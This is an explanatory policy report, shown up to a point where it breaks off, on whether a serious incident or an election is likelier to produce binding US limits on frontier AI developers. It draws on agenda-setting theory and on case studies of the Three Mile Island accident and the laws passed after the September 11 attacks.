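# Crises, elections and binding AI rules: whether a serious incident is the likelier trigger of limits on frontier AI in the United States

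## What is a focusing event, and how can it lead to regulation without an election?

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. Oil spills, reactor accidents and terrorist attacks are the standard examples. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a government sometimes adopts a rule within months after refusing it for years, even though mostly the same people are in office.

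A focusing event could lead to limits on artificial intelligence in the United States without an election. Suppose that in spring a bill before Congress would require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The president opposes the bill and the committee chairs refuse to schedule a vote. In July an AI system causes serious harm. In October, with no election in between, the same chairs bring the bill to the floor and the same president signs it. The bill could also become law if voters replaced the president or the majority in Congress and the newcomers passed it. Either way, the result is a binding constraint, meaning a legal duty or prohibition on frontier developers that a public authority can enforce. Judging which route is likelier first requires explaining how officials who stay in office come to reverse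 their positions.

### Birkland's definition

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He used it loosely, for disasters and crises, symbols that catch on (such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medical technology), and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) kept only the disasters and crises. It compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which required a definition with measurable features.

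A focusing event has to be sudden. A hurricane gives only a few days' notice and an earthquake gives none, and the shock produces what Anthony Downs in 1972 called "alarmed discovery". The event has to be relatively rare, since people may stop reacting to events that happen often. It has to do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify. The harm has to fall, or be able to fall, on a definable place or a "community of interest", a group of people with a common stake. Kingdon's comparison of aircraft and cars shows why concentration matters. Flying is statistically safer, but a plane crash kills many people at once in one place, while road deaths are spread across the country and the year. Policymakers and the public also have to learn of the event at almost the same time, which leaves an industry and its regulators little chance to settle the matter quietly first.

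Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events, and the adjective matters for forecasting. His later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), concedes that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody knows how much attention an event will focus until its effects have appeared. In his studies, that meant watching the following two years. Forecasters can therefore use the definition to identify candidate events, but not to estimate how likely each one is to focus attention.

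An event does not have to fit the definition of a focusing event to produce legislation. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) compared COVID-19 with each feature of the definition and found a poor match. The pandemic was harmful and rare, but it was global, it built up over weeks, and health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public did. Congress still enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, the first two days after its introduction. But a fast and expensive response to a crisis can leave the underlying rules unchanged. Almost all of this legislation paid for relief, testing and care or loosened the terms of existing programmes, and none of it tried to prevent the next pandemic.

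### Three streams and a window

Kingdon based his theory on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy. He described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about existing programmes or a focusing event can lead people to see a condition as a problem that government ought to deal with. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and with no particular event in mind. The politics stream includes the partisan make-up of government, the demands of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

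Occasionally a problem has people's attention, a proposal is ready, and officials are willing to act, all at the same time. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the resulting policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three. The person or group that has prepared the proposal and pushes it through while the window is open is called a policy entrepreneur. Legislators, lobbyists, academics and advocacy groups have all played this role.

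In Kingdon's scheme, either an incident or an election can open a policy window. The Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, summarizes his book and lists three things that open one: a new problem, a change of administration and a change in the national mood. An incident opens the window through the problem stream and an election through the politics stream, but each still needs the other two streams. After an incident, the sitting officials must become willing to act. After an election, the winners must consider AI important enough to address in their first year and must have a bill ready. Policy entrepreneurs can prepare for an election because its date is known. Windows close when the problem seems to have gone away, when the crisis passes, when a key official leaves, or when no single proposal prevails over its competitors.

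Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review of this literature for the Brookings Institution, reports the criticism that the scheme can describe almost anything and is hard to turn into predictions. This matters for historical cases because a historian can find three streams that met wherever a law passed. Later scholars have tried to fix this by using measurable signs, such as a sudden change in a social indicator, a technically feasible proposal, or weak organised opposition.

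### Why attention is the scarce resource

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy mostly stays the same. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, takes its name from evolutionary biology, where it describes long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) trace both the stability and the bursts to the limits of attention.

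Governments face thousands of issues and hand most of them to small communities of specialists, made up of agency staff, a few members of Congress and the affected industries. These communities work in parallel and out of public view. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. It depends on an institution that controls decisions and on a simple, favourable image of the subject. Civilian nuclear power, for example, was seen for years as a source of economic progress best left to engineers. Inside a monopoly, pressure for change meets counter-pressure, and policy changes in small steps.

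Congress as a whole and the president can take up only one or a few issues at a time. As Cairney (2011) writes in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore ninety-nine others. When an issue gets their attention, newcomers join the debate, rival ways of understanding the issue compete with the old one, and each step can amplify the next. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and between 1969 and 1972 federal spending on crime and justice doubled after inflation.

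Jones argues that sudden reversals usually come from a shift of attention, while preferences stay roughly the same. This explains how the spring and autumn votes could differ without any legislator being converted or replaced. A legislator may care about both economic growth and public safety all year. They vote against the licensing bill in spring, when it is discussed as a matter of competitiveness, but for it in autumn, after people have been hurt and the same bill is seen as a safety measure.

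There is good statistical evidence that American policy moves in lurches. Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly percentage changes in sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny changes than a bell curve would contain, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones. These data do not show that disasters cause the lurches, and the theory does not require that they do, since small events that pile up can set off a lurch just as a shock can.

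Policy theorists tend to doubt that elections bring major policy change. Cairney argues that specialist communities work in much the same way under either party, so a new president or a change in control of Congress seldom shifts policy radically. This is most true of subjects that stay technical and obscure. But Baumgartner and colleagues count an election that changes control of Congress among the outside forces that can make decision-makers reconsider an old choice. Issues that were prominent in the campaign would be the most likely to be reconsidered.

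### From the event to an enforceable rule

Before an incident can lead to a working limit on developers, people must pay attention and assign blame, groups must mobilise, a proposal must already be in draft, and it must be adopted by a vote or an order and then implemented. The process can fail at any of these steps.

A disaster does not automatically hold public attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for eighteen hurricanes: six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Public interest was significantly lower in both of the later groups. The suggested explanation, that misinformation and political polarisation had worn the public down, is plausible, but eighteen storms make a small sample, and searches don't measure legislators' interest. There is more direct evidence for AI. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff,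 who found that public attention to AI on social media influenced policymakers' attention when the discussion was about economic effects, but not when it was about ethics. A single incident may also not be enough. DeLeo and colleagues point to research on floods in which single events tended not to open policy windows, while repeated experience of the same problem did.

People then have to decide who was at fault. An event leads to regulation when enough of them see it as a failure of policy. Those responsible have good reason to call it unforeseeable, so that it looks like bad luck rather than negligence. By 2019 Birkland had dropped his earlier assumption that disasters make their own causes clear, and concluded that an event first produces many different explanations. After school shootings, people blamed guns, video games and lax parenting. After an AI incident, they would have a similar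 choice between blaming the person who misused the model, the business that deployed it and the developer that trained it. Blaming the user or the business leads more naturally to criminal penalties or rules for users than to limits on frontier developers.

Organised groups have to keep pressing the issue after reporters stop covering it. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland lists advocacy groups among the conditions for turning awareness into policy, along with media coverage, an issue that matters to much of the public, and existing ideas. Opponents also organise, and can fill the debate with their own account of the problem. In technology policy, they have unusual means of doing so. Khanal and colleagues (2025), as described by Signé, call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they define problems, supply solutions and lobby for them at the same time.

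A policy has to be drafted before a focusing event because there is no time to write it afterwards. Kingdon wrote that a focusing event needs an accompaniment. Birkland adds that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not by themselves create new policies. An existing proposal therefore tends to become the response, whether or not it fits the disaster. For example, conservatives had wanted many provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act for years before September 2001.

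An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a decision. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues (2015) that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a policy are combined into a proposal. In the decision window, its supporters have to overcome vetoes and party discipline and win enough votes. Defenders of existing policy benefit from delay at this stage. They can call quick action an exploitation of tragedy and wait for public alarm to fade as people see what a remedy would require. Downs called this rise and fall of public concern the issue-attention cycle.

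For a signed law to work, agencies must write rules, hire people who understand the technology and be prepared to punish violations, usually after the public has turned to something else. DeLeo and colleagues warn against treating a new statute as proof that anyone has learned anything, since many post-disaster laws only add money to existing programmes. But Baumgartner and colleagues note that institutions founded during a burst of attention often outlive it.

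If each of the six steps after the event had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice the steps are not independent, because a severe incident makes attention, blame and votes all more likely at once. The odds therefore depend on severity far more than a single figure can show.

### Turnover and pressure

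Elections can influence policy with or without a change of officeholders. *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) modelled both ways that American policy follows public opinion. An election can bring in new members who make different policy, or officials already in office can anticipate how current opinion will affect them at the next election and adjust in advance, which the paper calls rational anticipation. The study found that policy responds to opinion through both, in a mix that varies between the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. It examined the general liberalism of policy, so it does not show which mechanism is stronger after a disaster.

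Electoral turnover is a change in which party or person holds the presidency or a chamber of Congress. Electoral pressure is the effect of an approaching election on people already in office. If a senator switches sides on AI licensing in October for fear of the voters in November, a law passed with that vote belongs to the incident route, because electoral pressure helped it pass but no turnover had occurred. A new Congress convenes in early January and a new president takes office on January 20, so a law passed in the last weeks of the year is the work of the outgoing officials, whatever voters decided in November.

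### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

News reports often use "regulating AI" to describe government actions that differ in who takes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Outcome | Who makes it | What it can demand of a developer | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at the government's request | Nothing that carries a legal penalty | The company stops keeping it |
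| Executive order | The president | Duties only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president the power; otherwise it directs federal agencies | A later president revokes it |
| Agency rule | A federal agency | Legal duties, within the limits of the statute behind the rule | The agency repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | New duties, new penalties and new agencies to enforce them | Congress repeals it, it expires or a court strikes it down |

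The faster ways to regulate after an incident are mostly the weaker ones. A president can sign an executive order within days. An agency can make a rule only if a statute already covers the subject, and it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments on it, which takes months or years. A federal statute has to pass both chambers of Congress, and most bills need sixty of the Senate's hundred votes to get past a filibuster. State legislatures can pass their own statutes without waiting for the federal government.

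Executive orders are the hardest to classify. President Biden's order of October 2023 used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to legally require developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An order that only tells agencies to study AI, or to invite companies to submit their models for testing, does not bind developers.

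Weak measures can also end the chance to pass strong ones. If companies respond to an incident by promising safety tests and the president praises them for it, the problem may look solved, which is one reason Kingdon's windows close. But such promises can also lead to binding rules, by giving legislators a tested text that they later make compulsory.

### Five questions for each case

To tell an incident's contribution from an election's, one needs the same facts about every episode:

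- What proposal existed before the event, and how far had it got?
- Who held the presidency and each chamber of Congress at the time of the event, and who held them at adoption?
- What did the government adopt: a promise, an order, a rule or a statute?
- How much time passed between the event and adoption?
- Would the measure have passed without the event, or without a change of government?

The last question is counterfactual, and the other four supply most of the evidence for answering it. If a bill had been gaining votes each year, it would probably have passed anyway, and the event only hastened it. The evidence that the event mattered is strong when a bill had gone nowhere for a decade and then passed within months, in an unchanged Congress. The oil-spill legislation that Congress had left deadlocked for fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground comes close to this. If a majority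 changed hands first and no disaster intervened, turnover explains the law. In some cases the two causes are hard to separate, because a crisis can help to bring down a government, and the law that follows may have needed both.

Choosing cases by their results would bias the comparison. Birkland admits that researchers in his field tend to study policy areas where disasters are common, and anyone who traces famous laws back to their causes will find a disaster behind many of them. The comparison must also include disasters that produced no law and elections that changed the government but not the rules. AI safety writers who expect a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger danger seriously, are making a claim about all of these events.

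## What did the Three Mile Island accident change in nuclear regulation?

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 caused almost no measurable physical harm. Federal regulators still began to impose new duties on reactor owners within months, under the same president and Congress. The case closely fits the incident route to binding rules, but one large difference from AI is that a regulator with the power to shut down reactors already existed.

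### The accident

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of the plant's Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose in its cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, and no gauge measured how much water covered the core, so the operators did not realise that they were losing coolant. They cut back the emergency water supply because another reading suggested that the system was filling up. The core overheated and about half of it melted. Engineers did not find strong evidence of the melting until 1985.

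Very little radiation reached the public. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above the usual background dose. A chest X-ray gives about 6. Walker (2004), the NRC's own historian, reviews the later health studies in *Three Mile Island*, his history of the accident. In one, University of Pittsburgh researchers followed 32,135 people who lived within five miles of the plant and found virtually no difference between expected and observed cancers through 1998. A University of North Carolina team argued in 1997 that the releases did raise rates of leukaemia and lung cancer, but most specialists disagree.

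People were frightened by how little the experts knew. For five days, officials debated whether to evacuate the area while lacking reliable information about the state of the reactor. In a New York Times–CBS poll that April, 46% of respondents approved of building more nuclear plants, down from 69% in July 1977. But in a Gallup survey taken the same week, 65% opposed closing all the reactors already running.

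### What the regulator required

The NRC acted before the presidential inquiry had reported. Between 1 April and 26 July 1979 it sent nine bulletins to operating plants and reviewed the owners' responses. In May it set up a task force to draw lessons from the accident. The group's recommendations, made within three months, included control-room instruments that directly show how much coolant is in the core and whether the relief valve is open. The NRC then sent owners a letter setting out requirements based largely on this work and warning them to expect more after the inquiry reported.

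President Carter had announced that inquiry on 5 April. He chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead it. The White House kept people with strong views for or against nuclear power off the panel. The Kemeny Commission took more than 150 depositions and reported on 30 October.

The Kemeny Commission's main contribution was to shift blame away from the operators. In July the NRC's inspection office had attributed the accident largely to operator mistakes. The commission agreed that human failures had turned a minor malfunction into a major accident, but it traced those failures to poor training, confusing control rooms and inattentive regulators. Time, in *Energy: Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, reported the commission's finding that the operators' training had met the NRC's standards, but the standards themselves were shallow.

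The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, had also been warned. In 1977 a similar sequence of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. That year an engineer named Carlyle Michelson drafted an analysis of how a water-level reading could mislead operators, as it later did at Three Mile Island. Both the manufacturer and the NRC received drafts, but neither acted on them or warned other plants about Davis-Besse. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. Staff could label a problem "generic", meaning that it applied to several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. These findings made it hard to blame the accident on bad luck or on one night shift.

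When Carter responded on 7 December, the NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out its reforms. He supported this pause but urged the agency to end it within six months. He also replaced the NRC's chairman and promised a plan to strengthen the chairman's powers. He did not accept the Kemeny Commission's proposal to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. His staff opposed the proposal, and no key members of Congress supported it.

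Electoral pressure was part of these deliberations. Carter's advisers feared that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown of California would use antinuclear feeling to challenge him for the 1980 Democratic nomination. They also worried about energy supplies, since oil prices were rising and people had been anxious about gasoline that summer. A temporary pause addressed both concerns better than a long moratorium would have.

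The NRC staff gathered the reforms into an Action Plan (NUREG-0660), much of which still needed decisions. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (NUREG-0737), a November 1980 letter to owners of operating reactors and applicants for operating licences, listed the requirements that the agency had approved for implementation. Over the following years the NRC tightened operator training and staffing, made owners improve instruments and safety equipment, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It had started the inspector programme in 1977, so the accident sped up a reform already under way.

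The emergency planning rule of August 1980 was the most controversial of the new duties. The NRC had set two planning zones around each plant, one of about ten miles for direct exposure to radiation and one of about fifty miles for contaminated food. Under the rule, the NRC would not approve a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan, and owners of existing plants had to develop adequate procedures. State and local governments had to take part in the planning, so a county could obstruct a finished reactor by refusing to cooperate. The industry and many members of Congress had objected to the rule for this reason.

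### The industry's own inspector

The utilities moved at least as fast as the government. Within two weeks of the accident, their chief executives had formed a committee to coordinate a response. Four industry groups announced plans on 28 June for a national institute to set benchmarks of excellence, as Mattson (1979) recorded for the NRC's commissioners in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*. The Kemeny Commission reported four months after that announcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in January 1980 with $11 million a year from the utilities and plans for a staff of two hundred.

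One motive was the fear that a serious accident at one badly run plant could ruin every other owner. Members of INPO's board told the NRC that the industry had mistaken compliance with regulations for safety. Industry leaders also hoped that better management would give the NRC less reason to intervene.

INPO inspects plants, with staff from other utilities on its teams, and rates them in confidence. Its standards are not law and it cannot revoke a licence, but according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium, and INPO can take its complaints to the company's board and press for a shutdown. Some members resisted in the first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more authority. Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, told E&E News for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that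 INPO's assessments were far more intrusive than the NRC's.

INPO's self-regulation was stronger than an ordinary voluntary commitment, partly because the NRC backed it. The NRC endorses selected INPO programmes, and both bodies can put pressure on the same company. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. It closed the plant for two years, while INPO pressured the utility's board into replacing the company's top managers. Safety indicators across the industry improved steadily after the mid-1980s, but INPO and the NRC were both active throughout, so it is unclear how well self-regulation would have worked alone.

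### Why the NRC could act without a new law

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a federal licence. Congress gave the NRC this licensing power in the mid-1970s, when it separated the regulation of nuclear energy from its promotion. The NRC could refuse, suspend or attach conditions to a licence, and could order changes to plants that were running or half built. Being refused a licence would be expensive for the utilities, which expected to finish thirty-eight new plants by the end of 1982 and could earn nothing from them without operating licences. The undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which had been shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, stayed closed for more than six years, at first on the NRC's orders and at the end because of court injunctions.

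The NRC issued the emergency planning rule and approved the requirements in NUREG-0737 before Ronald Reagan succeeded Jimmy Carter in January 1981, so electoral turnover does not explain why it adopted them. Putting them into practice took years longer. The NRC is an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, and Carter could pick its chairman and urge it to act but could not write its rules.

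The response was weaker where the NRC lacked legal authority. Its inspectors cited the plant's operator for 148 violations. The fines would have totaled $725,000, but a statutory limit reduced them to $155,000. The NRC also could not make states write emergency plans. In July 1979, less than four months after the accident, senators narrowly rejected proposals to let the agency supply plans for states that refused. They did so three times, on the grounds that the proposals were federal intrusion.

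The main obstacle to using Three Mile Island as a guide to AI is that nuclear regulators had already had licensing powers for a quarter of a century. A company needs no federal licence to train or release a frontier model in the United States, so after an AI incident Congress would first have to pass a law creating similar powers. The Senate's votes in 1979 suggest that even a frightening accident may not be enough to get such a law passed.

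It is also hard to say how much of the new regulation was due to the accident, because rules were already multiplying. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff showing that federal guides on reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. More would surely have followed even without the accident. The attention to operators and control rooms is easier to credit to the accident, because the 1977 warnings had reached the right people but changed nothing.

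### Did the accident stop nuclear construction?

Reactor orders in the United States were falling before the Three Mile Island accident, which popular accounts say ended reactor construction there. By Walker's figures, utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of the 191 projects then planned or under way and cancelled nine. The government predicted in 1973 that more than a thousand plants would be running by 2000, but by 1978 it expected five hundred at most, and perhaps only two hundred.

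Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They had explained why in an earlier essay, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (2011). Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that to continue, but after the oil shocks it grew by about 3% a year. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade to build. Utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered after 1973.

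These figures show that the industry was in trouble before March 1979. The accident may still have contributed to its decline, since 60% of the cancellations came afterwards, when high interest rates, surplus capacity and new safety requirements also gave utilities reasons to cancel.

The best evidence for a large effect comes from reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compiled construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Pielke reports their finding that American reactors still unfinished when the accident happened had a median cost 2.8 times as high as those completed before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. He attributes much of this to regulators who changed the requirements during construction, which forced builders to redesign and redo finished work.

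The accident cannot explain all of the 2.8, because costs were already climbing steeply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that builders started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Reactors completed in the 1980s would probably have cost more even without the accident. Their costs also varied widely. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of the study's authors worked, summarised the study in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The summary points to St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took only six years and cost relatively little. This suggests that new rules were not the only cause of high costs.

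Touran (2020), a nuclear engineer, gives a much lower estimate for one part of the cost. He estimates that retrofits (changes to plants after their original design) raised capital costs by about 28% on average, but that only 12% of that spending was related to Three Mile Island, which implies an increase of roughly 3%. This figure covers only retrofits, and delay may have mattered more. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) make this point in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, even though they think others exaggerate the accident's importance. Lovering and colleagues counted "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, so they missed the extra borrowing caused by longer building times.

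At the other extreme, Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and that expanding nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They say the country was on the path to energy independence, with a goal of a thousand plants by 2000. But the government had given up its forecast of a thousand plants before the accident, so such a large estimate of avoidable deaths is hard to accept.

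The evidence suggests only that the accident made reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to finish, by an amount researchers have not established. Many owners finished them anyway, and American nuclear generation more than doubled by 1990. We can't know whether utilities would otherwise have started ordering reactors again in the 1980s, but with so much spare capacity they had little reason to.

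### A field already divided

Birkland rates the accident as a fairly weak focusing event. He contrasts it with the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which did highly visible damage and after which Congress passed a law. The effects of Three Mile Island were intangible and the politics were already highly polarised, so the results were less concrete.

Walker's history supports the part about polarisation. By one estimate, print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400% between 1972 and 1976. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had been campaigning against reactors since 1972, and the board of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had voted for a nuclear moratorium in 1974. The accident brought few new arguments but gave each side new evidence. Critics could say that a chain of small failures had destroyed a reactor core, as they had warned, while supporters could reply that the containment building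 had held and the neighbours were unharmed.

The NRC imposed new requirements that owners had to obey and pay for, and some survive even as the federal government has recently begun to loosen nuclear regulation. "Less concrete" fairly describes what happened in Congress, but it understates these requirements. Opponents of nuclear power instead wanted, above all, a moratorium on new construction permits. The Kemeny Commission, which had no strong partisans among its members, came within a few votes of recommending one.

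## How did the September 11 attacks produce new law within weeks?

After hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, Congress created new powers, whereas the regulator that responded to Three Mile Island used powers it already had. Congress passed the first two laws without any change of government. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance, took just over six weeks. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which set up the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over airport security, took less than ten weeks. The Homeland Security Act took more than a year and passed only after a midterm election. A fourth law, which reorganised the intelligence agencies, came in December 2004, after a public inquiry into the attacks.

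| Law | Signed | Days after the attacks | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 | 357–66 | 98–1 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 19 November 2001 | 69 | 410–9 | Unanimous |
| Homeland Security Act | 25 November 2002 | 440 | 299–121 | 90–9 |

### Surveillance powers that Congress had refused

Attorney General John Ashcroft gave Congress his proposals on 19 September 2001. The Senate passed a first version by 96 to 1 on 11 October. The House passed a similar bill the next day by 337 to 79, according to Voteview (2001), a database of congressional votes. After almost two weeks of informal bargaining, both chambers approved a final text. It allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, in intelligence cases. It also let investigators pass grand jury evidence to intelligence agencies and let the FBI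 seek court orders for business records.

Some of these ideas were old. In May 1995, a month after the Oklahoma City bombing, the Democratic senator Joseph Lieberman proposed extending emergency wiretaps to terrorism cases. Republicans, including Ashcroft, who was then a senator, defeated the proposal in a largely party-line vote. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, recalled this in the 2001 debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*. In July 2000 the Clinton administration proposed its own changes to electronic surveillance law. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Too Little, Too Late* (2000) described them as highly unlikely to pass that year.

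Ashcroft's reversal fits the theory that a shift of attention can change a vote. But he had also changed jobs, and an attorney general has more reason than a senator to want investigative powers.

### Why a divided Congress agreed

Either party could have stopped the PATRIOT Act. Republicans held the presidency under George W. Bush and a majority in the House, while Democrats had controlled the Senate since Jim Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party that spring. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 313* (2001) shows a narrow Democratic lead, with 50 Democrats, 49 Republicans and one independent.

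Divided control forced the administration to bargain, which made the bill easier for doubters to accept. The Senate insisted on rules against money laundering. Many of the new surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. The administration tried and failed to remove this expiry date, known as a sunset, in the final negotiations. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, supported the sunset.

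Congressional leaders also made it politically risky to vote no. Armey had wanted separate votes on the measures in Ashcroft's package. The Cato Institute, a critic of the law, says leaders overruled him because they feared public criticism from the attorney general. The White House preferred a single vote, which it could present as a test of support for the president. Members therefore faced a kind of electoral pressure, even though the next election was a year away.

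Most of the act expanded the government's powers over people under investigation, who had no lobby, but the money-laundering title put duties on banks. According to Voteview's summary of the House vote (2001), it barred American banks from holding accounts for foreign shell banks (banks with no physical presence anywhere) and raised the maximum civil penalty for money laundering from $10,000 to $1 million. Congress can therefore bind a powerful industry within weeks. However, these duties were part of a larger package that few members dared to oppose, and a bill to license frontier AI developers might have to pass alone.

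### Airport security and the airlines

The airport law is a closer parallel to AI regulation, because a private industry had spent years resisting stricter rules. In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. Many people suspected terrorism, and President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore. The disaster prompted new anti-terrorism proposals, although investigators eventually attributed it to an accidental explosion of fumes in a fuel tank.

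The Gore Commission, formally the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security (1997), wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set standards for the workers who screened passengers, and suggested licensing as one way to raise those standards. It also called for fingerprint checks on everyone with access to secure areas and about $100 million a year in federal money for equipment.

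*FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans* (Pasternak, 2001), published a few weeks after the attacks, traced what had become of the commission's 31 security recommendations. On 16 September the FAA told the White House that it had "completed" 25 of them, but its own memo showed that few were working as planned. Explosives detectors that could examine 225 bags an hour were checking fewer than 225 a day. The airlines hired companies to run the checkpoints, and these companies generally paid the minimum wage. Their staff turnover at major airports averaged 126% a year in the late 1990s.

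Airlines had objected to the cost of several proposals. They persuaded the commission to drop a plan to match every checked bag to a passenger on board and to use spot checks instead. According to *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, an FAA-funded study had found that full matching would delay 14% of flights by an average of seven minutes and cost 25 to 52 cents per passenger. The group also counted $62.9 million in federal lobbying by the nine largest airlines and their trade association between 1997 and 2000. The FAA also slowed changes by taking years to write rules, and the Postal Service resisted screening parcels for fear of losing customers.

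On 11 October 2001 the Senate voted 100 to 0 for a bill that would make screeners at the busiest airports federal employees. But the White House and some House Republican leaders objected to hiring more than 18,000 federal workers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate*. On 1 November the House voted 286 to 139 for its own bill, which put federal agents in charge but allowed contractors to do the screening. The compromise required most airports to switch to federal screeners within a year and keep them for at least two more, according to Government Executive's *Congress passes bill federalizing airport security* (2001).

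The new law went well beyond the proposals already in draft. The Gore Commission had wanted the FAA to remain in charge, and had thought it worth considering a non-profit screening company funded by the airlines. In 2000, Congress had required 40 hours of training for screeners, and by early October 2001 an FAA rule setting standards for screening companies only had to be published. The attacks probably sped up that rule slightly, but it is hard to see how Congress could have passed a federal takeover of screening without them.

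Airlines also had a new reason to accept federal control, because frightened passengers had stopped flying. Senator Ernest Hollings, who helped broker the compromise, called it "an airline stimulus bill" as well as a security measure. AI companies would have a similar motive only if an incident made customers afraid to use their products.

### Homeland security and the 2002 election

The idea for a homeland security department came from a commission that met almost no opposition because it had drawn almost no attention. President Clinton and Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed in 1998 to set up a broad review of national security under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. On 31 January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. It proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the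 Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*, newspaper editorial boards showed little interest in the first of the commission's three reports, and Congress held about half a dozen brief hearings on the last, one of which only two senators attended. In March 2001, Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create the agency, but ProPublica's *H.R.1158* (2001) lists no major action on it after April.

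Electoral turnover had made this worse. The final report came out eleven days after Bush's inauguration, when both of the commission's original sponsors had left office. Rudman told the senators that experts had warned him people would never understand the danger "until it happens". But after the attacks, he thought that even adopting every recommendation immediately probably would not have prevented them.

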